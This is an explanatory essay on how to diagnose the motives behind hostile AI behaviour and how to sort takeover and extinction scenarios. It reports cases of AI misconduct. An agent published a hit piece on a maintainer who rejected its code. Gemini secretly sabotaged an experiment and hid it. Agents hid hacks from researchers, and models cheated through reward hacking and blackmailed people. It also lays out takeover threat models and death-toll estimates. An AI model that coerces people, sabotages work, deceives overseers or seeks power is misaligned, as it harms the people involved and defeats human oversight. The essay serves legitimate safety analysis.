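If models learn blackmail from text, text about hostile AIs could be part of the cause. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested this by training several language models from scratch, varying only the text about AI in their training data. One model trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text with most discussion of AI removed, including fiction about evil AIs. Two more trained on ordinary web text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total. The AIs in these documents behaved badly for one model and well for the other.

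Each model then played an AI assistant and chose between a good and a bad action in thousands of short scenarios. The researchers had written synthetic documents for only some of these scenarios, so that they could test whether what the models learned from the documents also affected their choices in the others.

| What the model read about AI | Bad choices in scenarios with matching documents | Bad choices in the other scenarios |
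|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Very little | 31% | 22% |
| Extra text about misaligned AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Extra text about well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

Training on ordinary web text about AI made the models behave worse, by 14 to 18 percentage points. Adding stories about misaligned AIs had little further effect, and only in the scenarios the stories were written for. Examples of good behaviour had a far larger effect, which carried over to new scenarios. Similarly, when Anthropic trained a model on documents about the values it wanted Claude to have and stories about admirable AIs, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

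The effect of bad examples also depends on when a model reads them. Once all the models had received the same assistant training, the one that had read extra text about misaligned AIs throughout its early training made *fewer* bad choices than the one that had read ordinary web text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier for later training to remove. When they added the same kind of text only near the end of early training, the harm lasted.

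All of this evidence concerns instrumental motives. Tice and colleagues designed each bad option to be useful for a wide range of goals, for example by letting the AI avoid shutdown or gain resources. A model that picks these options has learned to act like Skynet. None of the scenarios tested whether it had also learned to act like AM and torture people for no further gain. The models were also small by current standards, and choosing between two written options is much simpler than carrying out a plan.

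### Common mistakes in reading the evidence

A model can do harm while role-playing, although people often dismiss hostile outputs as role-play. Microsoft's Bing Chat may only have been playing a part when it briefly threatened its users and expressed jealousy of their spouses, but a model that plays a villain while it controls an email account can still send a harmful email. Anthropic compares a language model to a method actor, whose beliefs about a character's emotions affect the performance.

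Role-play matters because it affects what the model will do next. Hostility that belongs to a character should disappear when the instructions describe someone else, while hostility that belongs to the model should turn up under many different instructions. An investigator can check which it is by changing only the character and rerunning the situation.

A second mistake is to take hostile words as evidence of hostile actions. The models with emergent misalignment mostly just talked, and Betley and colleagues caution that their tests may not predict how much harm a model could do in practice. It may be more dangerous to take calm words as evidence of good behaviour. In Anthropic's experiments, strengthening desperation in the model made it cheat more on programming tasks that it couldn't solve honestly. In some cases its written reasoning stayed calm and methodical throughout, so someone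 who looked only for angry language would have missed the cheating.

Models are also inconsistent. In *Steering blackmail through a model's emotional state*, a researcher gave Google's Gemma 3 12B the same prompt many times, and the model blackmailed an executive in about two-thirds of the runs. An agent with a firm ranking of outcomes would make the same choice each time, unless the options were nearly equal in value. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a split like this may mean only that both continuations were plausible.

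For this reason, how often a model does harm is weak evidence of how strongly it is motivated to do so. The rate is still useful for estimating damage. An agent that does harm in 1% of such situations will do harm about ten times in a thousand of them, whatever its motive.

A model may also realise that it is in a test. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) placed twelve models in a fictional AI company that was about to run an experiment the model had objected to. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. Only one other model hid its interference, and only once. Gemini was trying to stop an experiment, and hurting its colleagues would not have helped, so at most this was instrumental hostility.

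Gemini also wrote in 12 of the 20 runs that the situation might be a test, more often than any other model. It secretly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of those 12 runs, and in 4 of the 8 runs where it voiced no suspicion. The difference is too small to mean much. A model that suspects a test may behave better to pass it, or may behave worse because it thinks nothing is real and it is expected to play a villain. An investigator therefore can't simply correct for suspicion.

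This affects the perfect scores too. Claude Haiku 4.5 often wrote during the blackmail scenarios that it suspected a test, and Anthropic didn't trust the results to show how it would behave in a real emergency. A model can also learn to pass a particular test. Anthropic found that after training on similar scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Opus 4.5 and later models.

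Finally, published examples of misbehaviour aren't a random sample. Lynch and colleagues deliberately searched for failures and adjusted their scenarios to particular models, so a model with a low score may still misbehave in a scenario they didn't test. They also ran each model only 20 times. By their statistical method, a model that never misbehaved in those runs could still do so about 16% of the time.

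### A worked diagnosis

Volunteers maintain Matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. In February 2026, one of them, Scott Shambaugh, rejected a code change from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun because the project requires every change to involve a human who understands it. The agent then looked into his past work and published a post about him. Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the post accused him of prejudice, insecurity and fear of competition, and presented invented details as fact. A second post drew lessons from the dispute, including "Research is weaponizable" and "Fight back". The agent later apologised.

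The first question is whether the agent acted on its own. The AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) reproduces a later post by Shambaugh, in which the agent's anonymous operator denies having ordered or read the attack. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted autonomously, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human wrote it while posing as an AI. In the last two cases, the posts would be evidence of a person's motives. The rest of this diagnosis assumes that the agent acted alone.

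The agent had a plausible instrumental reason to publish the post. Its operator had told it to find and fix bugs in scientific software and submit the changes, and Shambaugh was blocking them. Lynch and colleagues interpret the post as an attempt to coerce him into reversing his decision. If so, the attempt was clumsy. The agent could have threatened to publish unless Shambaugh accepted the code, but it published first and lost that leverage, much as Claude did under strong anger. This makes revenge more plausible, though incompetence could also explain it. The agent might also have published the post to get readers to pressure him.

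The AI's choice of target fits either motive. It attacked the person who had rejected its code and accused him of treating it unjustly, which is consistent with retributive spite, but he was also the person whose decision it needed to change. General hostility to humans is a poor explanation, since the post called on projects to welcome contributions from anyone, "human or AI".

We can learn almost nothing from what the agent gave up, because an AI can research and write a thousand words with very little effort. The way the attack ended is only slightly more informative. The agent apologised, attacked nobody else, and kept offering code to other projects, which is evidence against a strong wish for revenge. However, it may have apologised out of obedience, since its operator had told it to "act more professional" after it reported the criticism it was getting, and the original post stayed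 online.

The agent's instructions explain much of its tone. Its personality file described it as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, to call things out, not to let "humans or AI bully or intimidate you", and not to be an asshole. The agent could edit the file, and the operator didn't know when some of the more combative lines had appeared. Shambaugh finds the file remarkable mainly for how tame it is, since it contained no instruction to be malicious.

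The operator also switched the agent between models from several companies, so its aggression may have come from the file and the agent's recent history rather than from a lasting hostility in any one model. An investigator who examined only the model that wrote the post might find nothing unusual.

The most likely explanation is instrumental hostility from a persona primed to treat rejection as an insult. Retributive spite is possible but has weaker support, and there is almost no sign of a general wish to harm people. Researchers could learn more by giving several models the same file and the same rejection, then changing one thing at a time. One version would leave out the combative lines. In another, a different maintainer would accept the code before the agent had written anything about Shambaugh. If the agent attacked him anyway, getting that code accepted could no longer be its motive,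 and revenge would become the better explanation.

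## How to sort accounts of AI catastrophe by the hostility they predict

Most well-known accounts of AI catastrophe predict that people would die because they were in the way, and very few predict an AI that values the deaths themselves. Accounts labeled "indifference" may still differ on whether the AI attacks anyone deliberately, so it helps to ask what the AI would gain from each death.

### People as obstacles

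Yudkowsky and Soares belong to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects a superintelligence built with anything like current methods to kill everyone. MIRI's *The Problem* starts from the kind of AI that companies want to sell, one that can finish a project lasting months. Such an AI has to notice obstacles and find ways around them, and the essay treats this persistence as essentially the same thing as pursuing a goal. Its example is the chess program Stockfish, which never goes easy on an opponent and changes its plan as soon as the opponent blocks it. If an AI's goal is to move a ball up a hill, a person who gets in the way is an obstacle just as a wall is. So is a person who tries to shut the AI down or give it a different goal.

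MIRI describes several ways such an AI could end human life. It could use up the air, water and sunlight that people need, or its factories could give off so much heat and waste that the Earth became uninhabitable within months. Both would be side-effect harm, and MIRI compares the victims to crabgrass at a construction site. Soares argued that the AI might also kill people to stop them from building a rival. That would be instrumental hostility, even without malice.

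However, Stockfish can't make an illegal move, so the chess comparison doesn't show whether a persistent AI would respect a limit it could break. MIRI doubts that training can instil such limits. It compares a trained AI to a tiger that has learned not to eat its trainer, and says a slightly smarter tiger would realise that the whip stops being a threat once the trainer is dead. The analogy illustrates instrumental hostility well, but it doesn't show that training teaches AIs only to avoid punishment.

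### Subgoals that nobody assigned

Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, worries about *subgoals*, his word for instrumental goals that an AI works out for itself to carry out a task. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, reports his example of an AI told to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent AI would conclude that the best way is to get rid of people, but a really smart one would realise that people wanted less carbon dioxide so they could live in a better world.

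Killing people to cut carbon emissions is instrumental hostility. The AI would kill them because of what they emit, even if they posed no threat to it and owned nothing it wanted. It would have little reason to kill someone who emits almost nothing, and it would lose its reason to kill anyone if it found an easier way to remove carbon dioxide from the air.

Hinton's example offers less reassurance about smarter AIs than it seems to, because an AI could understand what people meant and still pursue what they literally asked for. Hinton appears to accept this, since he also says that present AIs are mainly concerned with achieving whatever goal people give them, not with human well-being. Explaining the assignment would stop an AI that had misread it, but not one that had understood the intention and didn't care about it.

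He also describes a milder outcome, in which a much smarter AI often takes control away from people simply because that is how to get things done. It wouldn't have to hurt anyone. In November 2026 he again made the danger conditional, saying that there is a real problem if AI "saw us as an obstacle to getting what it wanted" (quoted in Kennedy, 2026, *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*).

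### Why an incentive is not yet an attack

Suppose an AI has a 90% chance of finishing its task if its operators can interrupt it, and a 95% chance if it stops them from doing so. If finishing is all that counts, it has an incentive to stop them. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that this establishes little. Developers may have trained the AI with rewards, but that doesn't show that it tries to maximise anything once it is in use. It may not notice the advantage, or may have no means of blocking its operators. It may also be wrong about the world, so that resisting them makes failure more likely. Even successful resistance is far from a catastrophe. Predicting one also requires explaining why the harm would spread and why nobody could reverse it.

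Their paper therefore doesn't predict one kind of hostility, and is more useful as a check on accounts that do. Hinton's carbon dioxide story gives the AI an incentive but assumes it could kill people on a large scale. MIRI tries to connect incentive to action with its argument about persistence, which is mainly about AIs that don't exist yet.

Some evidence from existing systems bears on that gap. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in a coordinated attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Ma, Hinton said the agents were instructed to work out how to exploit a software flaw, and that they also learned to collaborate and conspired to hide their actions from researchers. The agents acted on an incentive that nobody had intended to give them. But they deceived people to complete a task, which is much less hostile than attacking them, and the task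 itself was to break into something.

### An AI that waits until people are harmless

In one ending of AI 2027, a forecast written as a story, the leading American AI company refuses to slow down. Its AI, Agent-4, designs a successor whose only goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4 by gathering power and eliminating threats. The successor could plausibly launch a coup by the end of 2027, but people might still be able to shut it down, so it makes itself useful. Later, the American and Chinese AIs design a joint successor, Consensus-1, which waits even longer. People get cures for most diseases and a luxurious basic income. In 2030 Consensus-1 runs out of room for its factories, finds people too much of an impediment, and kills most of them with biological weapons. Its drones then kill the few survivors, including sailors on submarines.

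This is instrumental hostility over resources, but one of the usual tests, whether the AI leaves harmless people alone, would wrongly suggest terminal hostility. The AI is peaceful while people can hurt it and attacks once they can't. Yet an AI that intends to attack has a good reason to wait until attacking is safe, and in this story people still occupy land that it wants. The sailors are harder to explain, since a submarine takes up no land. Perhaps the AI kills them as a precaution. In the story, it cares a great deal about reliably succeeding, and hunting down a few survivors would take almost none of its resources.

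The AI's interest in preserving and imitating humans also counts against malice. Its robots scan the victims' brains for future study or revival, and it later creates human-like creatures that sit in offices and approve of everything it does. It seems to have preferences about things that resemble people, but none that protect actual people. These details show only what the forecasters found plausible, since they chose what the AI wanted.

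The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) is a later version of the AI 2027 scenario in which nobody exterminates humanity. A different writer wrote it with help from the AI 2027 team. In this version, Agent-4 has close competitors and resists being shut down. It helps terrorist groups make viruses, and together with a Chinese AI it gains influence over several countries' weapons. But the two AIs put their chance of a takeover at only 10%, so they offer to leave Earth alone in return for three-quarters of the rest of the universe. Agent-4 cares no more about people than it did in AI 2027. It spares them because a deal is worth more to it than a war, as the bargaining model would predict. The new version also makes alignment slightly easier and the US government more competent, so we can't attribute the happier ending to any one change.

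### Losing power without an attack

In *gradual disempowerment*, people lose control of their future without any AI attacking them. For example, a finance ministry lets an AI draft its budget. A few years later the AI also makes the smaller spending decisions, and the ministry lets go of the staff who could have checked its work. Eventually nobody there can write a budget, and every other ministry is in the same position. Sienicki and Sienicki describe this as a transfer of authority that erodes human influence and then removes the realistic ways of regaining it. They stress that delegation alone doesn't amount to permanent disempowerment, because people may still be able to overrule or replace the AI.

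Peaceful disempowerment requires no hostility at any stage, so an investigator looking for a hostile motive might find none and wrongly conclude that all was well. An investigator could also mistake the lead-up to an attack for peaceful disempowerment. In AI 2027, the two look the same during the year before the killing. Leaders only appear to lead, and the public trusts the AI more with every week that passes without treachery. The absence of an attack is therefore weak evidence about what an AI would do with more power.

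### Delusions, extreme morals and villains

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, rejects the claim that training will inevitably lead powerful AIs to seek power. Amodei thinks this claim mistakes a vague argument about incentives for proof. It assumes that an AI single-mindedly pursues one narrow goal, whereas Anthropic's researchers have found that models inherit a wide range of humanlike motivations, or personas, from the text they learn from. Later training seems to select among these personas more than it gives the model a new goal.

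On this view, many different states of mind could lead to a catastrophe. The essay lists several without distinguishing those in which the harm would be a means from those in which it would be an end.

The clearest case of mistaken instrumental reasoning is an AI that concludes it is in a video game and has to defeat all the other players. It kills people to win, and may think that nobody really dies. Good evidence that the deaths are real should stop it. If it understood that they were real and kept killing, it would value people's defeat for its own sake.

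A paranoid AI makes a similar mistake when it attacks people because it wrongly believes they are about to attack it. Evidence could also help here, although a paranoid AI might treat every reassurance as part of a plot. Amodei mentions paranoid and violent personalities together, but they belong in different categories. If an AI hurts people because it likes violence, its hostility is terminal and doesn't depend on a false belief that evidence could correct.

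An AI that reaches extreme moral conclusions could be instrumentally or terminally hostile. Amodei imagines an AI that decides to exterminate humanity because people eat animals or have driven some species to extinction. If the AI kills people to stop them from eating animals, its hostility is instrumental, and it would have no reason to continue if everyone gave up meat. It is probably also reasoning badly, since closing the slaughterhouses would work too. But killing people can't bring back an extinct species, so unless the AI is trying to protect the species that remain, it is punishing a past wrong for its own sake, which is retributive spite.

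A laboratory experiment produced something similar on a small scale. Anthropic gave Claude training data suggesting that Anthropic was evil, and Claude then deceived and subverted Anthropic's employees, believing it should undermine evil people. Claude could have been trying to prevent harm or to punish. Offering it proof that the company had reformed would help to distinguish these motives, because Claude would still have a reason to act only if it wanted to punish.

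An AI that rebels because it has read science fiction might adopt the motive of the character it copies. It would be instrumentally hostile if it copied Skynet and terminally hostile if it copied AM. Or it may have no motive beyond doing what it expects AIs to do. Neither label fits that case well, and preventing it would mean changing what the AI expects of itself.

The last of these personas enjoys the idea of being an evil mastermind more than anything a mastermind's plans might achieve, so resources or safety wouldn't satisfy it. It might still value the role and not the harm. One could test this by offering it a convincing simulation without real victims. If it insisted on real victims, it would be terminally hostile. Because a mastermind needs somebody to defeat, it is safer to assume terminal hostility until someone has run such a test.

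Amodei has since sounded more urgent, suggesting in a later essay that serious risks from autonomous AI "may not be far behind" biological ones. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, reports a warning that swarms of agents could take over the internet in as little as six months. Such warnings concern what AIs may soon be able to do and don't support one motive over another.

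### The accounts side by side

The table gives some accounts more than one row, because they predict different kinds of hostility in different circumstances.

| Account | Hostility predicted | Trigger | What would end it | Who is targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, while people can build a rival | Instrumental | The AI has an easy way to eliminate possible rivals | People lose the means to build one | Potential builders, or everyone if that is easier |
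| MIRI, once people are no threat | None (side-effect harm) | Construction makes the Earth uninhabitable | The AI gives human survival enough weight to build elsewhere | Nobody |
| Hinton's carbon dioxide example | Instrumental | Human emissions keep the AI from its target | An easier way to reach the target, or concern for what people meant | People who cause emissions |
| AI 2027, race ending | Instrumental | The AI wants human land and can take it safely | Enough room elsewhere, and no remaining risk from people | Everyone, including survivors in hiding |
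| Gradual disempowerment | None | People come to depend on AI decisions | People take decisions back while they still can | Nobody |
| Amodei, video game or paranoia | Instrumental, from a false belief | The AI misjudges its situation | Evidence that the AI accepts | Supposed players or enemies |
| Amodei, killing to protect animals | Instrumental | People keep harming animals | The harm stops | People who cause the harm, or all humans |
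| Amodei, killing to punish extinctions | Terminal (retributive spite) | The AI blames people for a past wrong | The AI stops wanting to punish | Those it blames, possibly all humans |
| Amodei, rebellion from fiction | Depends on the character | The situation resembles a story | The AI expects something different of itself | Whoever plays the part of its makers |
| Amodei, violent persona or evil mastermind | Terminal, or attachment to a role | The AI gets an opportunity | The persona changes | Whoever the persona wants to hurt or defeat |

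The table has no row for malicious designers because whoever trains the AI chooses its targets and decides whether it values the harm. Sienicki and Sienicki treat harmful human use as a separate path to catastrophe, since the AI may be doing what its user wants.

### Changing one assumption

Adding a small chance that people build a rival can move MIRI's account from the first row to the second. Suppose a superintelligence wants to cover the Earth with computers and gives people's lives no weight. If people have a 2% chance of building a rival that would make the AI lose 1,000 units of whatever it values, removing that risk is worth 20 units to it. Releasing a deadly virus would use up only 1 unit, so it releases the virus.

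Now suppose the AI already controls every factory that can make advanced chips, so people cannot build a rival, and everything else stays the same. Releasing the virus would still use up 1 unit but would gain the AI nothing, so it starts building without releasing the virus. The heat from its computers still kills everyone over the following months.

The AI has the same goal and the same indifference in both versions. The difference would matter to people who had found shelter from the heat, for example in a sealed colony on a distant moon. The AI would have a reason to pursue them if they could build a rival there. Otherwise, it would have no reason to until it wanted the moon as well. In the first version, people could also try to trade their chip factories for their lives, but in the second they have already lost the factories.

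### How to tell a goal from a persona

MIRI expects an attack to come from a goal that the AI pursues regardless of the character it displays, while Amodei thinks an attack could come from the character itself. Both expect AIs to become more coherent as they take on longer tasks, so evidence of growing coherence won't settle the disagreement.

One of Anthropic's experiments supports the persona picture, at least for the model tested. Researchers told Claude not to cheat but trained it in environments where cheating was possible. Claude cheated, decided that it must be a "bad person", and began to behave destructively in other ways. The researchers solved this by telling Claude to cheat whenever it could, explaining that this would help them understand the environments. Cheating was just as useful to Claude with permission, but it no longer made Claude bad. If Claude's other bad behaviour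 had served a hidden goal, permission to cheat should have made little difference.

If researchers varied both a model's character and how much it stood to lose, and the amount of harm depended on the stakes more than on the character, a goal would be the better explanation. Researchers could also block the model's first plan and see what it does next. A model that is acting out a familiar story may stop when the story no longer fits, while one with a goal should look for other ways to achieve it, including ways that no fictional villain has tried.

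A broader test would compare models from different developers, since companies give their models different personalities. The results would support MIRI's account if the models sought power in much the same way as they became more capable, and Amodei's if each model's behaviour still depended on the character its developer had chosen. Similar behaviour would be weaker evidence for MIRI's account if the models had learned from the same stories, because they might then also share a persona.

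Researchers can also look inside the models. Amodei mentions a hypothesis that Claude still runs on mechanisms it first developed to simulate characters, such as those in a novel. If other models work this way, that would explain why researchers can raise or lower emergent misalignment with persona vectors. The goal-directed picture would gain support if researchers found a representation of some outcome that the model steers towards whichever character it plays, and if altering that representation changed the model's plans.

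Other findings fit both accounts. When Anthropic's researchers altered a test model so that it believed nobody was evaluating it, it became more misaligned. A model hiding a goal would do that, but so would a model playing someone who behaves well only under supervision. Ma reports that some of the OpenAI agents' hacks took place after the company had added extra safeguards. MIRI predicts this kind of persistence, but a model playing a determined hacker might persist too.

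The two accounts may also converge, since Amodei allows that power-seeking could be part of a persona. An AI that kept such a persona for months, under every instruction, would plan much as MIRI expects. Researchers could no longer learn where its motives came from by varying its character, so they would have to run these tests earlier, while a few new instructions can still change how it behaves.

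## How to estimate who would be killed, and how many

An AI's motive affects the death toll mainly by determining when the killing stops. An AI with instrumental hostility may stop after few deaths, while one with terminal hostility can continue after all resistance has ended. In Ryan Greenblatt's 2025 estimate, however, most of the extinction risk comes from AIs that ruin the conditions people need to live while building something else, without either kind of hostility.

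### When an AI would kill selectively

Conquerors rarely kill everyone. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) gives the example of the Netherlands, a country of 9 million people that surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 of them, or about 0.01%. (The figure excludes soldiers who died in the fighting.) The surrender ended the killing that served the conquest, but it didn't protect people whom the conquerors wanted dead. Over the next five years, the occupiers murdered more than 100,000 Jews from the Netherlands, about three quarters of the country's Jewish population, who posed no military threat.

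In comments on his Redwood Research post, Greenblatt argues that human coups are surprisingly bloodless, often because avoiding bloodshed is the plotters' best strategy, and that this probably carries over to AI. Several readers objected that plotters want a population to rule and foreign countries to trade with, whereas an AI may need neither. Whether the comparison holds depends on the AI's situation, which can change.

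Suppose an AI has taken control of a country of a million people, 1,000 of whom have the skills to damage the AI. While people still run the power grid, killing everyone would also deprive the AI of their work, which is worth 40 units to it. The table shows what the AI would lose under each option.

| What the AI does | While people run the grid | Once robots run the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the 1,000 and kills them | 30 | 30 |
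| Guards everyone | 50 | 50 |
| Kills everyone | 60 (20, plus 40 in lost work) | 20 |

The AI kills selectively at first and indiscriminately later, although its attitude hasn't changed and nobody has become more dangerous. Once people's work is worth nothing to it, telling them apart takes more resources than killing them all. It would go back to looking for the 1,000 if it placed even a small value on the lives of the other 999,000, more than 10 units in total. A terminally hostile AI would kill everyone at the start, without waiting for the robots, if the additional deaths were worth more than 30 units to it.

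*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a scenario with the same turning point. AIs that have won a war keep the surviving humans comfortable and entertained until machines can run the economy alone. Then the AIs use the survivors and the rest of the biosphere as raw material.

Critch and Tsimerman sort events that kill all or nearly all humans by whether anyone intended to kill. They count an event as intentional even if the killer targeted only some of the victims, by analogy with the legal doctrine of transferred intent, under which someone who murders one person and kills a crowd in the process has murdered the crowd too. This rule is reasonable for assigning blame but less useful for predicting who dies. It puts an AI that wants a thousand people dead and is indifferent to bystanders in the same category as an AI that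 wants everyone dead. The bystanders would survive the first AI if it had a more precise way to reach its targets.

### What Greenblatt's estimate contains

If misaligned AIs take over, Greenblatt expects about half of the people now living to die, and he puts the chance of human extinction at about 25%. In Redwood Research's post, extinction means that the takeover leads to the death of every human within 300 years. A person counts as dead if an AI changes them so drastically, without their informed consent, that they become someone else. People whose brains an AI has scanned and now runs on a computer don't count as dead, provided they would accept this on reflection.

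The estimate has three parts, which correspond roughly to the motives in this table.

| Why people die | Main motive | Chance of extinction | Deaths more broadly |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AIs' industry makes Earth uninhabitable | Indifference | 15% | 25% chance that a large fraction die, including the 15% |
| Killing helps the AIs win or keep power | Instrumental hostility | 5%, if industry hasn't caused extinction | 25% of people on average, on the same condition |
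| The AIs actively want to kill people, or do something to them that amounts to it | A preference about people, which may be terminal hostility | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths, including the 4% |

The 5% applies only to the 85% of cases in which industrial expansion hasn't already killed everyone, so it adds 4.25 percentage points. The three parts add up to 15 + 4.25 + 4 = 23.25%, which Greenblatt gives as about 25%. In the other 75% of cases he expects 35% of people to die, which adds roughly another 25% of humanity to the expected toll, for a total of about half.

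An active wish to kill therefore accounts for about a sixth of the extinction risk, and indifference for nearly two thirds. Killing for power contributes far more to the number of deaths than to the chance of extinction, as we would expect, because the motive to kill usually ends when resistance ends.

The parts of Greenblatt's estimate don't match the motives exactly. The part for industrial expansion includes killing people who are mildly in the way, which is instrumental hostility. The third part includes an AI that rewires everyone's brains to approve of it, possibly without wishing anyone harm, and an AI that kills people to carry out a threat against somebody else. Terminal hostility in the strict sense therefore gets less than 4%.

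The figures for industrial expansion come from several guesses. Greenblatt gives an 85% chance that the AIs have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, because they care a little or because someone else would reward them for it. If they do, he thinks there is about a 15% chance that the motive isn't enough. The AIs might be in too much of a hurry, be in an industrial race with each other, or never act on such a minor goal. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.85 gives a 72% chance that the motive exists and is sufficient. He lowers the remaining 28% to 25% because some AIs may not want to expand quickly.

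A reader who thinks that training could easily produce spite may want to raise the 4%. One reason to raise it is that Greenblatt expects extinction in only half of the cases where an active wish to kill causes many deaths. If the AI wants everyone dead and has all the power, most of those cases should end in extinction, which would bring the figure closer to 8%. The next table shows how the total changes if the other two parts stay the same and the cases don't overlap.

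| Extinction from an active wish to kill | Total chance of extinction | Share of the total due to the wish |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 23% | 17% |
| 8% | 27% | 29% |
| 12% | 31% | 38% |
| 20% | 39% | 51% |

The extinction risk from an AI's wish to kill would have to be five times Greenblatt's estimate to make up half of the total extinction risk. Even then, extinction would still be less likely than not.

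None of these numbers is firm. Greenblatt calls the post "pretty low-effort notes". His rough numbers in 2023 implied a one-in-three chance of extinction after a takeover, and he later lowered them. After publishing the 2025 estimate, he raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion kills most people to about 35%. He also thinks it shouldn't matter much to most people's decisions whether extinction after a takeover is 10% or 90% likely, because a takeover would be terrible either way. That is fair for deciding whether to prevent a takeover, but someone who wants to know which people are in danger still needs the separate estimates behind the total.

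### A billionth of the resources

The largest part of the estimate depends on how much an AI would have to give up to let people live. Soares and Christiano argued about this in 2023, in the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*. Christiano guessed that keeping Earth habitable would delay an AI's expansion by closer to a month than a year, so he thought killing everyone would gain it only a billionth or a trillionth more resources. He concluded that even a tiny preference about humans, in either direction, would matter more than the resources. He thought Soares should have been arguing about whether AIs would have such preferences.

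Suppose everything an AI could ever obtain is worth a trillion units to it, and sparing humanity would mean giving up a billionth of that, or 1,000 units. If the AI values human survival at 2,000 units, nearly everyone lives. If it gives human survival no value, people die as a side effect, though some could escape by getting out of its way. If it values human deaths at 2,000 units, it would give up as much as 2,000 units to kill even those who got out of its way. Evaluators would probably struggle to detect a preference this small in either direction, since it amounts to two billionths of what the AI cares about.

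Christiano thought it quite plausible that an AI would care slightly about humans. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and he thought most societies would spend far more than that to preserve the environment, treat fictional characters well or respect gods they don't believe in. He expected preferences to form messily in AIs too, with many ways for an AI to end up caring a little about the civilisation that made it. He still put the chance that a takeover would kill billions at around 50%.

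Soares replied that he meant his post only to explain why a completely indifferent AI would kill people. He had also written that getting an AI to care even a tiny bit, once it is very capable and has reflected on its values, is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. But he thought it moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about something *like* humans. He expected such an AI to build an improved imitation of humans, which he counts as killing us. He compared this to people preserving nature but redesigning it so that wild animals no longer suffer, which would make it no longer the nature they started with.

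The two disagree partly about what would satisfy a slight preference. The human-like creatures in AI 2027 might satisfy an AI that likes having something human around, but the people alive today are safe only if the AI's preference is about them.

Another objection, from a reader of Greenblatt's post, is that an AI that values humans slightly may still spend nothing on them. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents just buys peaches, rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples. A billionth of the reachable universe could still be a whole galaxy, and an AI that likes humans a little may prefer what it could do with the galaxy. In the example above, the AI has to value human survival at more than 1,000 units, not just more than zero.

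Greenblatt answered that he meant an AI that cares enough to accept that loss, and that people have preferences of this kind. He thinks even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain an extra galaxy. This shows that such preferences can exist, at least in minds that evolved among other people, but it doesn't show that training is likely to produce them.

Even if Christiano is right, a slight liking protects people only when the AI gives up almost nothing by sparing them. Greenblatt doesn't expect it to prevent many deaths during the takeover itself, when leaving people alive could cause the AI to lose.

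### Few deaths or nearly everyone

An expected toll of 50% could mean that half of humanity is certain to die, or that there is an even chance of everyone dying. One critic of Greenblatt's estimate thinks outcomes in the middle are unlikely, mainly because people would fight back. If an AI's factories were about to make Earth uninhabitable, people would resist as hard as they could. Either they would defeat the AI early, or it would exterminate them to end the threat. For only half of humanity to die, the AI would need an odd mix of attitudes, caring enough about people to disarm them without killing them, but not enough to stop its pollution from killing billions.

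The critic adds that societies limit deaths until their defences fail, and then lose people very quickly. An army may protect civilians from a genocidal enemy for years, but a massacre can follow within days of the army's defeat. An AI that keeps growing more powerful would also soon have far more power than it needed to kill everyone, so it is unlikely to have just enough to kill half. On this view, a takeover would kill about 89% of people on average, mostly because it would usually kill nearly everyone.

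If people fight back, both the death toll and the AI's motive change. People who would have died as a side effect become obstacles, which gives an AI that had ignored them a reason to attack. Accepting the objection therefore means moving part of Greenblatt's 15% from indifference to instrumental hostility.

But the objection assumes that people can still fight, which may not be true after a takeover. Greenblatt suggests that the AIs could build shelters and move people into them before doing the worst damage, which would probably delay them by less than a month. Critch and Tsimerman describe a case in which people do resist and it makes little difference. In their scenario, machines gradually take over farmland for their own use. They quickly kill the humans who protest violently, and most of the others starve over the next few years because nobody grows food for them.

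The objection also leaves out surrender and selective hatred. An instrumentally hostile AI may gain little by killing a population that has surrendered, if guarding it takes few resources. An AI with retributive or group-specific spite might kill every member of one group and no one else, and if the group were large, the death toll would fall between the extremes. The case for extreme outcomes justifies shifting some probability towards them, but it doesn't rule out intermediate ones.

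### Whether extinction requires an AI that intends it

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025 by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, examines whether an AI could use nuclear war, pandemics or climate change to kill every human, but not whether it would try. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American.

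The team judged extinction possible but very hard to bring about, because people are numerous, adaptable and spread across the planet. A disaster that killed 99.99% of them would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. Vermeer also writes that none of the team's extinction scenarios could happen by accident.

According to the team, an AI would need four things to succeed:

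- an objective to cause extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it is doing for long enough
- the ability to keep going without people, because it would have to take further action after society began to collapse

The first of these requires intent, but not terminal hostility. An AI could aim at extinction as a means, for instance to stop anyone from ever building a rival. The intent could also come from a person. The Sociable's account of the report mentions that an AI could cause considerable devastation if someone programmed it to.

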